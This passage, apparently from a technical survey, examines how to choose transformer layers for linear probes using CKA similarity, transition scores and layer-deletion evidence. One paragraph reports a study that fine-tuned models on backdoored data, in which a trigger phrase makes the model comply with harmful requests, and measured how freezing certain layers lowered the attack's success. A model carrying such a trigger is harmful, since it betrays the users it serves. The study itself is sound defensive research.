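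Slow change of this kind does happen, at least in image models. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) tracked each image's nearest neighbours through the image classifier ResNet152. It reports that half of the neighbours changed over about 20 layers in one stage of the network and over about 30 in the next, but in a single layer in the last stage. Losing half the neighbours over 20 layers can mean losing as little as 2.5% per layer, which few thresholds would catch.

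A threshold can also separate similar layers. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (Cheng, 2026) measured CKA across the layers of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, and found a sharp transition after layer 16. A threshold rule would put layers 16 and 32 in different blocks. They could still be similar if later layers undid part of the change, and adjacent scores alone can't show whether they are.

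A safer selection therefore needs the full matrix $M$, which holds the CKA of every pair of layers. A 12-layer model has 66 pairs instead of 11, and an 80-layer model has 3,160 instead of 79. With 10,000 texts, computing the matrix still takes only minutes on one modern GPU. The threshold rule must also change so that a new layer joins a block only if it is similar enough to every layer already there. In the worst case for the example, a cut-off of 0.8 then splits {6–11} after layer 9 and {2–5} after layer 3. If the cosines multiply, both blocks stay whole.

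### Transition scores from the full matrix

Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use the full matrix to find boundaries. Their score for the boundary between layers $l$ and $l+1$ is the distance between two neighbouring rows:

$$\delta_l = \lVert M_{l+1,:} - M_{l,:}\rVert_2$$

The input is $M$, and the output is the set of boundaries where $\delta_l$ has a large peak. If we fill in the example's matrix by multiplying cosines, the score is 1.16 between layers 11 and 12, 0.96 between 1 and 2, and 0.89 between 5 and 6. No other boundary scores above 0.23. These are the same three boundaries as before, but the one between layers 5 and 6 now scores almost as high as the one between 1 and 2, because it separates two large blocks. A slow, steady drift would still be hard to see, since it produces a run of similar scores without a peak.

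Goel and colleagues built their method for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The draft model takes hidden states from a few of the large model's layers as input. The better its predictions, the more tokens the large model accepts per pass. Goel and colleagues' full algorithm, ELSI-C, takes as input activations from 200 conversations and a target number of layers.

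1. Compute each layer's matrix entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the layer's summed squared activations that lies along its $i$-th singular direction. Entropy is high when the activations spread over many directions. Start with several single-layer sets of high entropy.
2. For each set, join its activations with those of each candidate layer in turn. Compute the CKA between all these joined representations, and from it a transition score for each candidate.
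3. Extend each set with the candidates that have the highest transition scores, and of the resulting sets keep those with the highest entropy.
4. Repeat until the sets are large enough, then return the one with the highest entropy.

A simpler version, ELSI, uses entropy alone. The table gives the number of tokens per pass, averaged over the four combinations of draft size and sampling temperature that Goel and colleagues tested.

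| Layers the draft model reads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| Fixed rule: an early, a middle and a late layer | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| One layer, chosen by entropy | 4.28 | 4.33 |
| Three layers, chosen by entropy | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| Three layers, chosen by entropy and transitions | 4.29 | 4.28 |

Adding transitions to the criterion made the three-layer sets slightly worse on both models. On Llama, the resulting set did worse than both the fixed rule and a single layer chosen by entropy. The differences are small, though. Even a deliberately poor set for Qwen (layers 0, 1 and 35) reached 4.10.

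Goel and colleagues attribute the weak results on Llama to its broad regions of high CKA, where the choice of layer matters less. They may be right, but they calculated CKA from only 32 averaged rows per layer. With so few rows, ordinary CKA gives unrelated layers a score of about 0.60 even if the data effectively span only 50 directions. Some of the measured similarity between Llama's layers could come from this bias.

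Like a probe, a draft model reads activations from a frozen model, so the draft-model result is more relevant to probing than a fine-tuning result. It doesn't support choosing layers at transitions. But a draft model has to predict the next token, which may work best with different layers from those a truthfulness probe needs.

### Ranking layers by how much they change

The next two rules give every layer a score and keep a fixed number of layers. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, compare each layer's input with its output:

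$$I_l = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(R_{l-1}, R_l)$$

Here $R_l$ holds the last-token vectors after layer $l$, and $R_0$ holds the vectors before the first layer. The method takes texts from the task and a number $N$, and returns the $N$ layers with the largest $I_l$.

They used it to test whether LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen, needs matrices in every layer. With matrices in half the layers, the small text classifier DeBERTa-v3 averaged 88.2 on a set of language tasks, against 88.5 with matrices in all of them. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-2-7B improved from 42.9% to 47.3% with half the layers, while Gemma-7B fell from 75.1% to 74.6%.

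These results show that half the layers can be enough, but testing the criterion requires comparing it with other ways of picking half. Taking the middle layers, which requires no similarity measurements, did almost as well as choosing layers by CKA. On RoBERTa, another small classifier, CKA beat taking the middle layers by 0.2 points and taking every other layer by 0.4. On three 7B-scale models, it beat the middle layers in 13 of 24 comparisons. Its average advantage was about 0.5 points, mostly from a single gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-7B on a coding test.

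Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, look at neighbours on both sides. Each layer's score is its average CKA with the $k$ layers below and the $k$ layers above:

$$c_l = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\mathrm{CKA}(l,\,l-j)+\mathrm{CKA}(l,\,l+j)\big]$$

The inputs are the last-token activations from any test set and a value for $k$. The change points are the layers with the lowest $c_l$, and the paper's applications use the lowest five.

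Their goal was to predict which layers fine-tuning would affect most. After fine-tuning a model, they restored small groups of layers to their original weights and measured the loss on test data. The loss was higher when they restored layers with low $c_l$. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between $c_l$ and this loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, which hasn't had chat training, it ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so change points seem to have little or no special role in fine-tuning that model.

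Liu and colleagues also found that training only the five change points of Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered test loss faster than training the five layers with the highest $c_l$. They then fine-tuned models on data with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 35% of the time with no frozen layers, 17.7% with the five high-similarity layers frozen, and 9.0% with the five change points frozen. Both experiments compared the change points with the most static layers, which are a weaker baseline than evenly spaced ones.

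Both papers' findings are about a layer's weights, but a probe reads the hidden state that the layer outputs. A layer that responds strongly to training doesn't necessarily output the state that is easiest to probe.

Liu and colleagues also examined which directions of the activations changed at the change points of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first principal component stayed almost the same, and the drops in CKA mostly tracked changes in the second and third. Removing the first component at a change point mainly altered the format of the model's answers, while removing all three made the model reason through each option before answering. A transition can therefore reflect a change in only two or three directions out of thousands, and a probe that relies on the other directions may work equally well on both sides of the transition.

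### Splitting the stack and covering each part

Yang and colleagues choose layers that represent the stack well, regardless of where the changes between layers occur. Their method takes the full CKA matrix and a minimum gain, which they set to 0.008.

1. Leave out the first and last layers. Try every way to cut the rest into three consecutive regions of at least two layers, and keep the split that makes layers most similar within regions compared with between them. A 30-layer model has only 276 possible splits.
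2. In each region $R$, measure how well a set of chosen layers $S$ covers it:
$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{l\in R}\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{CKA}(l,s)$$
3. Begin with the single layer that has the highest coverage, which is usually near the middle of the region.
4. Add whichever layer raises coverage most. Stop when the best available gain is 0.008 or less, and return the layers chosen in all three regions.

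The search always produces three regions, even if the model has more or fewer. If we again fill in the example's matrix by multiplying cosines, the search divides layers 2–11 into {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6–11}. This puts a boundary between layers 3 and 4 even though their similarity is 0.97. The search then keeps seven of the ten available layers, namely 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11.

The stopping rule is also stricter about leaving out layers in short regions. In a region of two layers, the second layer raises coverage by half its dissimilarity to the first, so the rule keeps both unless their CKA is at least 0.984. In a region of 19 layers, the rule can leave out a layer whose CKA with the closest kept layer is only 0.85. The method kept both blocks in the middle region of LLaVA-1.6-7B (blocks 17 and 18), but only two of the 19 blocks in the middle region of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

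Yang and colleagues ran the closest available test of this method against even spacing. They trained draft models for SmolVLM-256M that read different sets of layers and learned how to weight them. SmolVLM-256M produced 3.17 tokens per pass with evenly spaced layers and 3.24 with CKA-selected layers. Most of the gain came from one visual mathematics benchmark, where the figure rose from 2.86 to 3.14. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was below 0.03. Each benchmark had 80 prompts, and the CKA set had ten layers while the evenly spaced set had nine. CKA selection therefore has at most a small advantage here, which may be noise.

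### Before a transition, after it or between two

The 12-layer example shows that the rules also differ in where their chosen layers fall relative to the transitions. For rules that need the full matrix, the table again fills it in by multiplying cosines.

| Rule | Layers kept in the example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.8 | One each from {1}, {2–5}, {6–11}, {12} | Left open |
| Three highest transition scores | One or both layers at 1–2, 5–6 and 11–12 | Left open |
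| Five lowest $c_l$, with $k=1$ | 1, 2, 6, 11, 12 | Both sides of a transition |
| Three highest $I_l$, leaving out layer 1 | 2, 6, 12 | Just after |
| Three regions with coverage | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 | Middle first, then the edges |

In published work, the choice seems to depend on the purpose. Miele and colleagues took layer 6, just after their transition, because they needed a layer that behaved like the ones above it. Cheng took layer 16, just before the transition in Qwen3-4B, and added layers 24 and 32 at regular intervals. Cheng wanted to train a separate model to generate the activations of a whole solution to a mathematics problem, then decode them into text. Activations from earlier layers might be easier to generate because they have gone through fewer transformations. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 11.2% with layer 32 alone to 28.4% with all three layers at the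 same total size. That is a good reason to use several layers, but layer 17 might have done as well as layer 16.

One reason to probe the layer just before a transition is that it contains everything its block has added to the residual stream, some of which may be harder to read after the large update that follows. If the transition computes the property of interest, the layer just after it is the earliest place to find that property. A property that builds up gradually may be clearest in the middle of a block or later. The best position probably varies by property, and we don't know it in advance.

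If the aim is to lose as little as possible by dropping layers, it is better to keep layers nearer the middle of a group than those at its ends. Suppose we can keep two layers from {6–11}. If we keep 6 and 11, layer 9 is two layers away from the closest kept one, so small changes can add up and the similarity between them could be as low as 0.85. If we keep 7 and 10, every dropped layer is next to a kept one, and the lowest measured similarity between adjacent layers is 0.95.

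Numbering errors matter more near a transition between groups of similar layers. Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run models, returns a list of hidden states that starts with the embedding. Yang and colleagues count blocks from 0, so their block 16 is entry 17 in that list. In the middle of a group of similar layers, being off by one does little harm. At the transition that Miele and colleagues measured, it would mean probing a layer whose CKA with the intended one is 0.162.

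### How many layers to keep

All five rules let the user set the length of the list, through a threshold, a minimum gain or a fixed number. The published results suggest that the first few layers chosen matter most. When Ogawa and colleagues applied LoRA to one, three, six and nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers, the average scores were 78.7, 83.7, 84.7 and 85.0. For Goel and colleagues' draft models, one well-chosen layer was nearly as good as three.

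*Latent-MOPD* (2026), which trains a student model to match the hidden states of several teacher models, found that the number of layers worth matching depends on whether the student and teachers come from the same model family. Within a family, matching the last three layers beat matching only the last one on eight of nine benchmarks under one training method and seven of nine under another. Across families, matching one layer did about as well as matching three. The paper used CKA to compare the same layer in different models, and it warns that CKA alone doesn't determine which layers are sufficient.

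For probing, it is more natural to set the list's length by limiting how different a dropped layer may be from the kept ones. We choose a cut-off $\tau$ and keep the smallest set of layers such that every dropped layer has a CKA of at least $\tau$ with a kept one. This is a stricter form of Yang and colleagues' coverage because it depends on the worst-covered layer rather than the average, and it doesn't need a fixed number of regions.

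In the example, layers 1 and 12 resemble no other layer, so both stay on the list. With $\tau = 0.9$, layer 3 can represent layers 2–5. If the cosines multiply, layer 8 can represent layers 6–11, and the short list is 1, 3, 8 and 12. In the worst case, layers 6–11 need both 7 and 10, and the list is 1, 3, 7, 10 and 12. Computing the full similarity matrix would show which list is right. With $\tau = 0.95$, the list is 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12 in both cases, which is half of the model's layers.

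The list will often include the first and last layers only because they are unusual. Yang and colleagues leave them out from the start, and someone who already knows that a property isn't readable at the bottom of the model can drop layer 1 as well. Choosing $\tau$ is harder, because even a CKA as high as 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees.

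## When similar layers give a probe the same information

Dropping a layer because it resembles another one is safe only if a probe does about as well on the layer we keep. Researchers sometimes take it for granted that it does. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026), for example, interprets high CKA between the late layers of image classifiers as a sign that those layers "contribute limited additional feature refinement". It bases this on CKA and a measure of dimensionality, without probing each layer. The mathematics supports the inference for an average task, but the particular task a probe is trained on may be an exception.

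### The case from invertible linear maps

Suppose the vectors at two layers are related by $h' = Ah + c$, where the matrix $A$ has an inverse. Take any probe on the first layer, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and set $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$ and $b' = b - w'\cdot c$. Then

$$w'\cdot h' + b' = w\cdot h + b,$$

so every text gets the same score from both probes. The same trick works in reverse. The two layers therefore offer exactly the same linear classifiers, and an unregularised probe can reach the same training loss on either, however much $A$ rotates or stretches the vectors.

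A real transformer layer isn't exactly linear, but it may be close to linear on a given set of texts. To check, we can fit a linear regression from one layer to the other and measure the share of variance it explains on held-out texts. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue for doing this in both directions, because a layer may discard information that no later map can restore. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, none of which was a transformer, and tested whether one layer, passed through a fitted linear map, could replace the other as input to its classifier. As reconstruction became nearly perfect in both directions, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1. Many pairs that reconstructed each other poorly also kept their accuracy.

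A layer can be dropped from the list to probe if a kept layer can linearly reproduce it, because any linear probe on the dropped layer then has an equivalent on the kept one. The dropped layer doesn't have to reproduce the kept layer. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it can't show which of the two to keep.

### CKA as agreement between readouts

There is also an argument from CKA itself. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA measures how well linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations of $n$ texts at the two layers, and let $z$ hold one target value per text. At the first layer, choose the weights $w$ that maximise

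$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w^* = \frac{1}{n\beta}X^\top z.$$

Define $v^*$ in the same way for $Y$. If the targets are random, with $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^*\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Yv^*\rVert^2}} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

If we label each text +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, the labels meet the condition on $z$, and $w^*$ points along the difference between the two class means. We can then build a difference-of-means probe at each of the two layers and measure how far the probes' scores agree. CKA is the average agreement over all possible coin flips, suitably normalised.

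The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real probes. The condition $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I$ means that the target for one text is uncorrelated with the target for any other, so two texts about the same thing are no more likely to share a label than any other two, which isn't true of real labels. The readout also penalizes only the size of the weights, so it is not least squares or logistic regression. Penalizing the size of the output instead gives a different score, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), that invertible linear maps leave unchanged. Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers to future work. The theorem is also about agreement on the texts used to fit the readouts, not accuracy on new texts.

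The average also gives more weight to features with high variance. A readout's response along each principal component is proportional to that component's variance. The agreement multiplies two such responses, so a feature with ten times the variance gets a hundred times the weight.

A criterion based on the worst case over tasks, instead of the average, would reject every pair of layers when the data are centred and there are more texts than dimensions. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, and under these conditions it is never above zero, because some set of labels is uncorrelated with every dimension.

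### Two cases where CKA misleads

Let the label be +1 for half the texts and −1 for the other half, so that its variance is 1. Suppose layer $l$ has a single feature, with variance 10, that is independent of the label. Layer $l+1$ keeps this feature and writes the label in a new direction. CKA compares squared variances, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10\times 10}{\sqrt{10^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+1^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{101}} = 0.995.$$

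Almost any threshold would treat these layers as interchangeable, yet a probe goes from chance to perfect.

If layer $l$ contains only the label, with variance 1, and layer $l+1$ adds an unrelated feature with variance 10, the CKA between the two layers is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. A probe for the label is perfect at layer $l$ and, given enough data, remains perfect at layer $l+1$, even though the CKA is low enough to look like a major transition.

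| | Label added | Unrelated feature added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Probe AUROC, layer $l$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probe AUROC, layer $l+1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of layer $l+1$ explained by layer $l$ | 91% | 9% |
| Variance of layer $l$ explained by layer $l+1$ | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement of the two layers' readouts for this label | 0 | 1 |

The last row applies Harvey and colleagues' readout to the one task we care about and gives the right answer both times. The average over tasks gives the wrong answer because it weights the large feature 100 times as heavily as the label. Linear regression is better than CKA at showing which layer to keep, but its score of 91% is still misleadingly high for a layer that contains no information about the label.

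Removing dominant dimensions, as recommended earlier, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose layer $l$ has 50 unrelated features, all with variance 1, and layer $l+1$ adds the label with variance 1 as well. No feature dominates, but CKA is $\sqrt{50/51}$, or 0.990. More generally, if a new feature's variance is a fraction $p$ of the old layer's total variance, and the old layer has participation ratio $D$, then

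$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+p^2D}}.$$

With $D = 50$, a feature with 1% of the variance lowers CKA to 0.998, and one with 0.1% lowers it to 0.99997, which rounds to 1.000. No practical CKA threshold can rule out such a feature, and a probe can still read it perfectly if nothing else varies in its direction.

### Evidence from BERT

Label information sits in low-variance directions in at least one language model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT, an early transformer with 768 dimensions, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between the same layer in two models trained from different random seeds. The CKA distance didn't reach this threshold until they had deleted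 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the deletion test on an image classifier, without the probe, and reports that CKA reached the threshold after an average of 99% of the components had been deleted.

No transformer layer deletes components in this way, but the experiment in reverse resembles the example in which a layer adds the label. Restoring the small components would raise the probe's accuracy by 17 points with little effect on CKA.

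Other scores were more sensitive. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, reached its threshold at about 85% of components, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of CCA reached its threshold at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But weighted CCA also placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of a model with a different random seed than from any other layer of its own model, so much of what it measures may be noise. Procrustes seems reasonable to use alongside CKA. Harvey and colleagues proved that, for suitably normalised layers, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, though individual readouts may differ more. The average difference can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the layers differ in many directions.

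Ding and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the inference. They took all 12 layers of ten BERT models, picked the layer whose probe was most accurate, and compared every other layer with it. Layers at a greater CKA distance from that layer usually had a larger gap in probe accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.91 for sentiment and 0.88 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. For two image tasks, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.37.

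The BERT correlations are high, but depth alone could explain much of this. Layers far from the best one tend to have different representations and worse probes, so any score that grows with distance in the stack would do fairly well. Choosing between neighbouring layers is a harder test. Ding and colleagues also had to train all the probes before they could identify the reference layer.

### Attention can bring in the label

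A layer's output is a function of its input, so all the token positions at layer $l+1$, taken together, can't contain anything about the label that layer $l$ lacked. A single position can still gain information about the label from one layer to the next, because attention moves information between positions.

Suppose each prompt gives a statement and then asks "Is this true?", and the probe reads the vector at the question mark. At layer 12, the model may already represent whether the statement is true, but only at the statement's last token. If an attention head in layer 13 copies this information to the question mark, the probe's accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect in one layer. The copy may occupy only a few directions and be small compared with the rest of the residual stream, in which case it barely lowers the CKA between the two layers at the question mark.

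A similarity curve measured at one position doesn't show which layers are interchangeable at another. Averaging over all tokens reduces this problem because the average includes the position where the information started. In a long prompt, though, that position makes up a tiny share of the average, and copying the information to many other positions can still make the label much easier to read.

### Regularisation and limited data make scale matter

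The invertible-map argument depends on the probe having no penalty on its weights. Suppose the label is a coordinate of ±1 at one layer and ±0.1 at another. A probe needs a weight of 5 at the first layer and 50 at the second to give scores of ±5. In the loss given earlier, with $\lambda = 1$ and 100 examples, the penalty is 0.125 at the first layer and 12.5 at the second. Giving both labels equal probability results in a loss of only 0.69, so the trained probe at the second layer has a weight much smaller than 50. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for a weight of 50 falls to 0.125.

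If the label were the only feature, the smaller weight wouldn't affect the AUROC, because shrinking all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The AUROC falls because the probe also uses other directions. A layer has thousands of them, and with 100 examples some will match the labels by chance. If those directions have more variance than the label, the probe can use them with a smaller weight penalty.

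*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between representations that accounts for the penalty in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights). After each representation is scaled to a total variance of 1, the distance bounds how much the predictions of two ridge regressions, one on each representation, can differ for any target of limited size. With a positive penalty, the distance is zero only if one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other. The distance does not change under any invertible linear map when there is no penalty.

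In the example where a layer adds the label, the GULP distance is 0.90 with a penalty of 0.01 but 0.09 with a penalty of 1, because a heavily penalised regression makes little use of the new feature. Whether two layers are interchangeable therefore depends partly on the probe. With a small penalty, GULP is better than CKA at detecting a new feature. But the distance is also large, at 0.99, when the layer adds an unrelated feature instead of the label, because another probe could be trained to predict that feature. Another limitation is that the bound is for ridge regression, while most probes use logistic regression.

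Leaving out the penalty doesn't remove the dependence on scale. If there are no more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly with many different weight vectors. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent converges first along the directions of greatest variance, so the solution depends on scale when there are more weights than examples or when training stops early. Standardising each dimension before training helps with differences in scale between dimensions, but not with low variance along a direction that combines many of them.

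### Large changes that have nothing to do with the label

A language model predicts the next token from its final vector at each position, so its later layers may make large updates that distinguish texts about to continue with a line break from texts about to continue with "The". If the label is whether an earlier statement was true, then, as in the example with the unrelated feature, CKA falls sharply but the label may be as readable as before. A layer that mainly determines the answer's format could have the same effect.

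To test the next-token explanation without labels, we can group the texts by the model's most likely next token, subtract each group's mean vector at both layers, and compute CKA again. If a dip mostly disappears, it came largely from differences between those groups. This test works badly when the model is about to answer "yes" or "no" to the question that the probe is meant to answer, because the subtraction then removes information about the label too.

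### When the inference is safe

Dropping one layer and keeping another is safe for a linear probe under these conditions:

1. The comparison uses the probe's own readout and the kind of text it will run on.
2. A linear map from the kept layer reproduces the dropped layer on held-out texts, including every low-variance direction that the label might use.
3. The label isn't so much smaller at the kept layer, relative to the other features, that the penalty or a shortage of examples prevents the probe from using it.

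High CKA alone doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. The second is the hardest to check. We can regress each principal component of the dropped layer on the whole kept layer and measure the variance explained for each component separately, because the overall figure can be high even when small components are poorly predicted. This needs several times as many texts as dimensions. In the example above, where a layer adds the label, the overall 91% would split into 100% for the unrelated feature and 0% for the label. In a real model, some small components will almost certainly be poorly predicted, and without labels we can't tell whether they matter.

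### Measuring similarity on the label

With labelled texts, we can compare the layers on the label itself. Harvey and colleagues suggest their readout agreement for a fixed target as a possible tool for comparisons of this kind. A version for two layers works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled texts at random into three parts.
2. On the first part, compute the difference between the class means at layer $l$. On the second part, do the same at layer $l+1$.
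3. Score each text in the third part along both directions. Correlate the two sets of scores and compute the AUROC of each.

It is important to use separate texts for each layer. If the same texts were used for both, even random labels would give high agreement, because chance differences between the two classes would appear in both layers. By Harvey and colleagues' theorem, the expected agreement would then in effect be CKA again.

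Small features require many labeled texts. If the label accounts for a fraction $p$ of a layer's variance, it takes about $1/p$ texts for the true difference between the class means to be as large as the sampling error. For a label with 0.1% of the variance, that is about 1,000 texts in each of the first two parts. Matched pairs such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Tokyo is in Spain" reduce the number needed, because whatever the two sentences share cancels out when the means are subtracted. But if the false sentences tend to mention different countries from the true ones, the difference between the means will also include the difference between the countries.

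The comparison also has to be repeated for every new property, though fine-grained labels can reduce this work. Almudévar and Ortega proved that layers interchangeable for a detailed task are also interchangeable for any task made by merging its categories, as long as the probe can represent the merger. A comparison using labels for several kinds of error could then also cover a probe for errors in general. However, a linear probe can't represent every merger. If three categories lie along a line, for example, it can't merge the outer two, because no single cut-off separates them from the middle one.

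The larger drawback is that the method now needs labels. Each difference of means is already a simple probe, and its AUROC is more direct evidence about a layer than any similarity score. The correlation is most useful for a monitor that combines layers. If the probes on two layers have equally good AUROCs but their scores correlate weakly within each class, they probably make different mistakes, and both may be worth keeping.

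## What is lost when redundant layers are left out

Some researchers delete layers from the model and measure how much its output changes. Others run the whole model but give a probe the outputs of fewer layers. Choosing which layers to probe leaves the model intact, so the probe experiments test more directly what is lost by leaving some out. These experiments are rarer, and much of the evidence that transformer layers are redundant comes from deleting layers.

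### Blocks of similar layers in fine-tuned models

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three small text encoders on twelve language tasks and computed CKA between all layers at the classifier token, whose final vector the model uses for its answer. On nearly every task, RoBERTa and ALBERT had two blocks of similar layers. In ALBERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the blocks were roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. Before fine-tuning, similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers, with no sharp boundary. The third model, ELECTRA, showed little block structure on most tasks.

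To test whether the late layers were redundant, they cut the top layers off each model and passed an intermediate layer's vector to the output head, the small classifier that normally takes the last layer's output. With four layers cut from RoBERTa, the original head scored 95.5 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.1 for the whole model. They also retrained the head at each layer while keeping everything below it frozen, in effect training a probe there. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, late layers worked about as well as the last one with either head. In ELECTRA, even the retrained heads quickly got worse once one or two layers were cut.

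This is some of the best evidence that CKA blocks can identify interchangeable layers, because the model without clear blocks was also the one whose late layers gave different results. But each model had been trained on the same labels that the head had to predict, so the label probably accounted for much of the variance at the classifier token. In an ordinary language model, it may account for far less, and CKA could miss the label. When Phang and colleagues trained heads on the encoders before fine-tuning them, the results were far worse at every layer.

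### Deleting one layer at a time

The residual connection makes it easy to delete a layer's update, because the next layer then receives the earlier vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in such a test. Deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper mentions similar results for ResNets, which are image models with residual connections, and treats them as strong support for the idea that adjacent layers encode similar representations.

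Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original top next-token predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. But there were exceptions at both ends of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

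In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. If neighbouring layers did the same work, deleting one should be nearly harmless. The swaps show only that two layers can often do their work in either order. Lad and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2's robustness comes partly from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Deletion results may therefore depend on how the model was trained as well as on how similar its layers are.

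The losses also depend on the test. A layer that looks redundant on one measure can be essential on another, even with the same model and questions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and evaluated both models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they scored the models by the probability of each answer option, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and late layers also caused large drops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, deleting certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, sharply reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

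### Choosing layers to delete by similarity

Deleting many layers requires a rule for choosing them. *ShortGPT*, by Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), introduced a "block influence" score, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and removed the layers with the lowest scores first. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose whole runs of consecutive layers to remove. As they removed more layers from Llama-2-70B, accuracy held up at first on MMLU but fell immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

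Dorszewski and colleagues applied block influence to their speech models, which they had fine-tuned to recognise 35 spoken words. They could delete 25–42% of the layers without retraining and keep 95% of the original accuracy. But the similarity scores added little, because deleting layers in order from the front, while keeping the very first, worked almost as well and required no measurements.

The block structure mattered in these speech models. Removing all of either block made accuracy collapse, and in one of the four models, removing only half of the first block lowered it. By analogy, a short list of layers to probe should include at least one from every large block. Even spacing usually does this too. The smaller block had four or five layers, so taking every fourth layer would always include one of them.

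### Small changes that matter to the model

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue that the cosine score is a poor guide to which layers a model needs. They prove that for any set of distinct labelled texts and any score $\epsilon > 0$, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly and has one intermediate layer with a score of exactly $\epsilon$, lower than that of any other layer. Deleting that layer reduces the model's accuracy to zero.

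The construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose the residual stream has length 1, and a layer adds $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ in an unused direction, with the sign giving the right answer. The cosine between its input and output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.01^2}} = 0.99995,$$

so the layer's score is only 0.00005. If the next layer multiplies that direction by 1,000, the answer dominates the final vector. Without the small addition there is nothing to multiply, and the model can only guess. (The proof also arranges for the guess to be wrong every time.) The other layers get higher scores by making large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

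The theorem shows that such a transformer exists, but not that trained models resemble it. To test whether they do, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers from the test, which are obviously important. Deleting layers with higher scores tended to cause larger losses, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (magnitude 0.46) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). The score failed most clearly for layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low score even though deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to chance on a set of difficult science questions.

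Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 remaining layers by cosine score and by loss of accuracy. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts any difference, even third place instead of fourth. A random order would put 27 of 28 layers in the wrong place on average, or 96.4%, so the figure will almost always be high unless the two rankings are nearly identical. If several layers barely affect accuracy, noise also determines their order. The researchers count 53.6% of the cases as substantial errors, which is more informative, and the correlations are more informative still.

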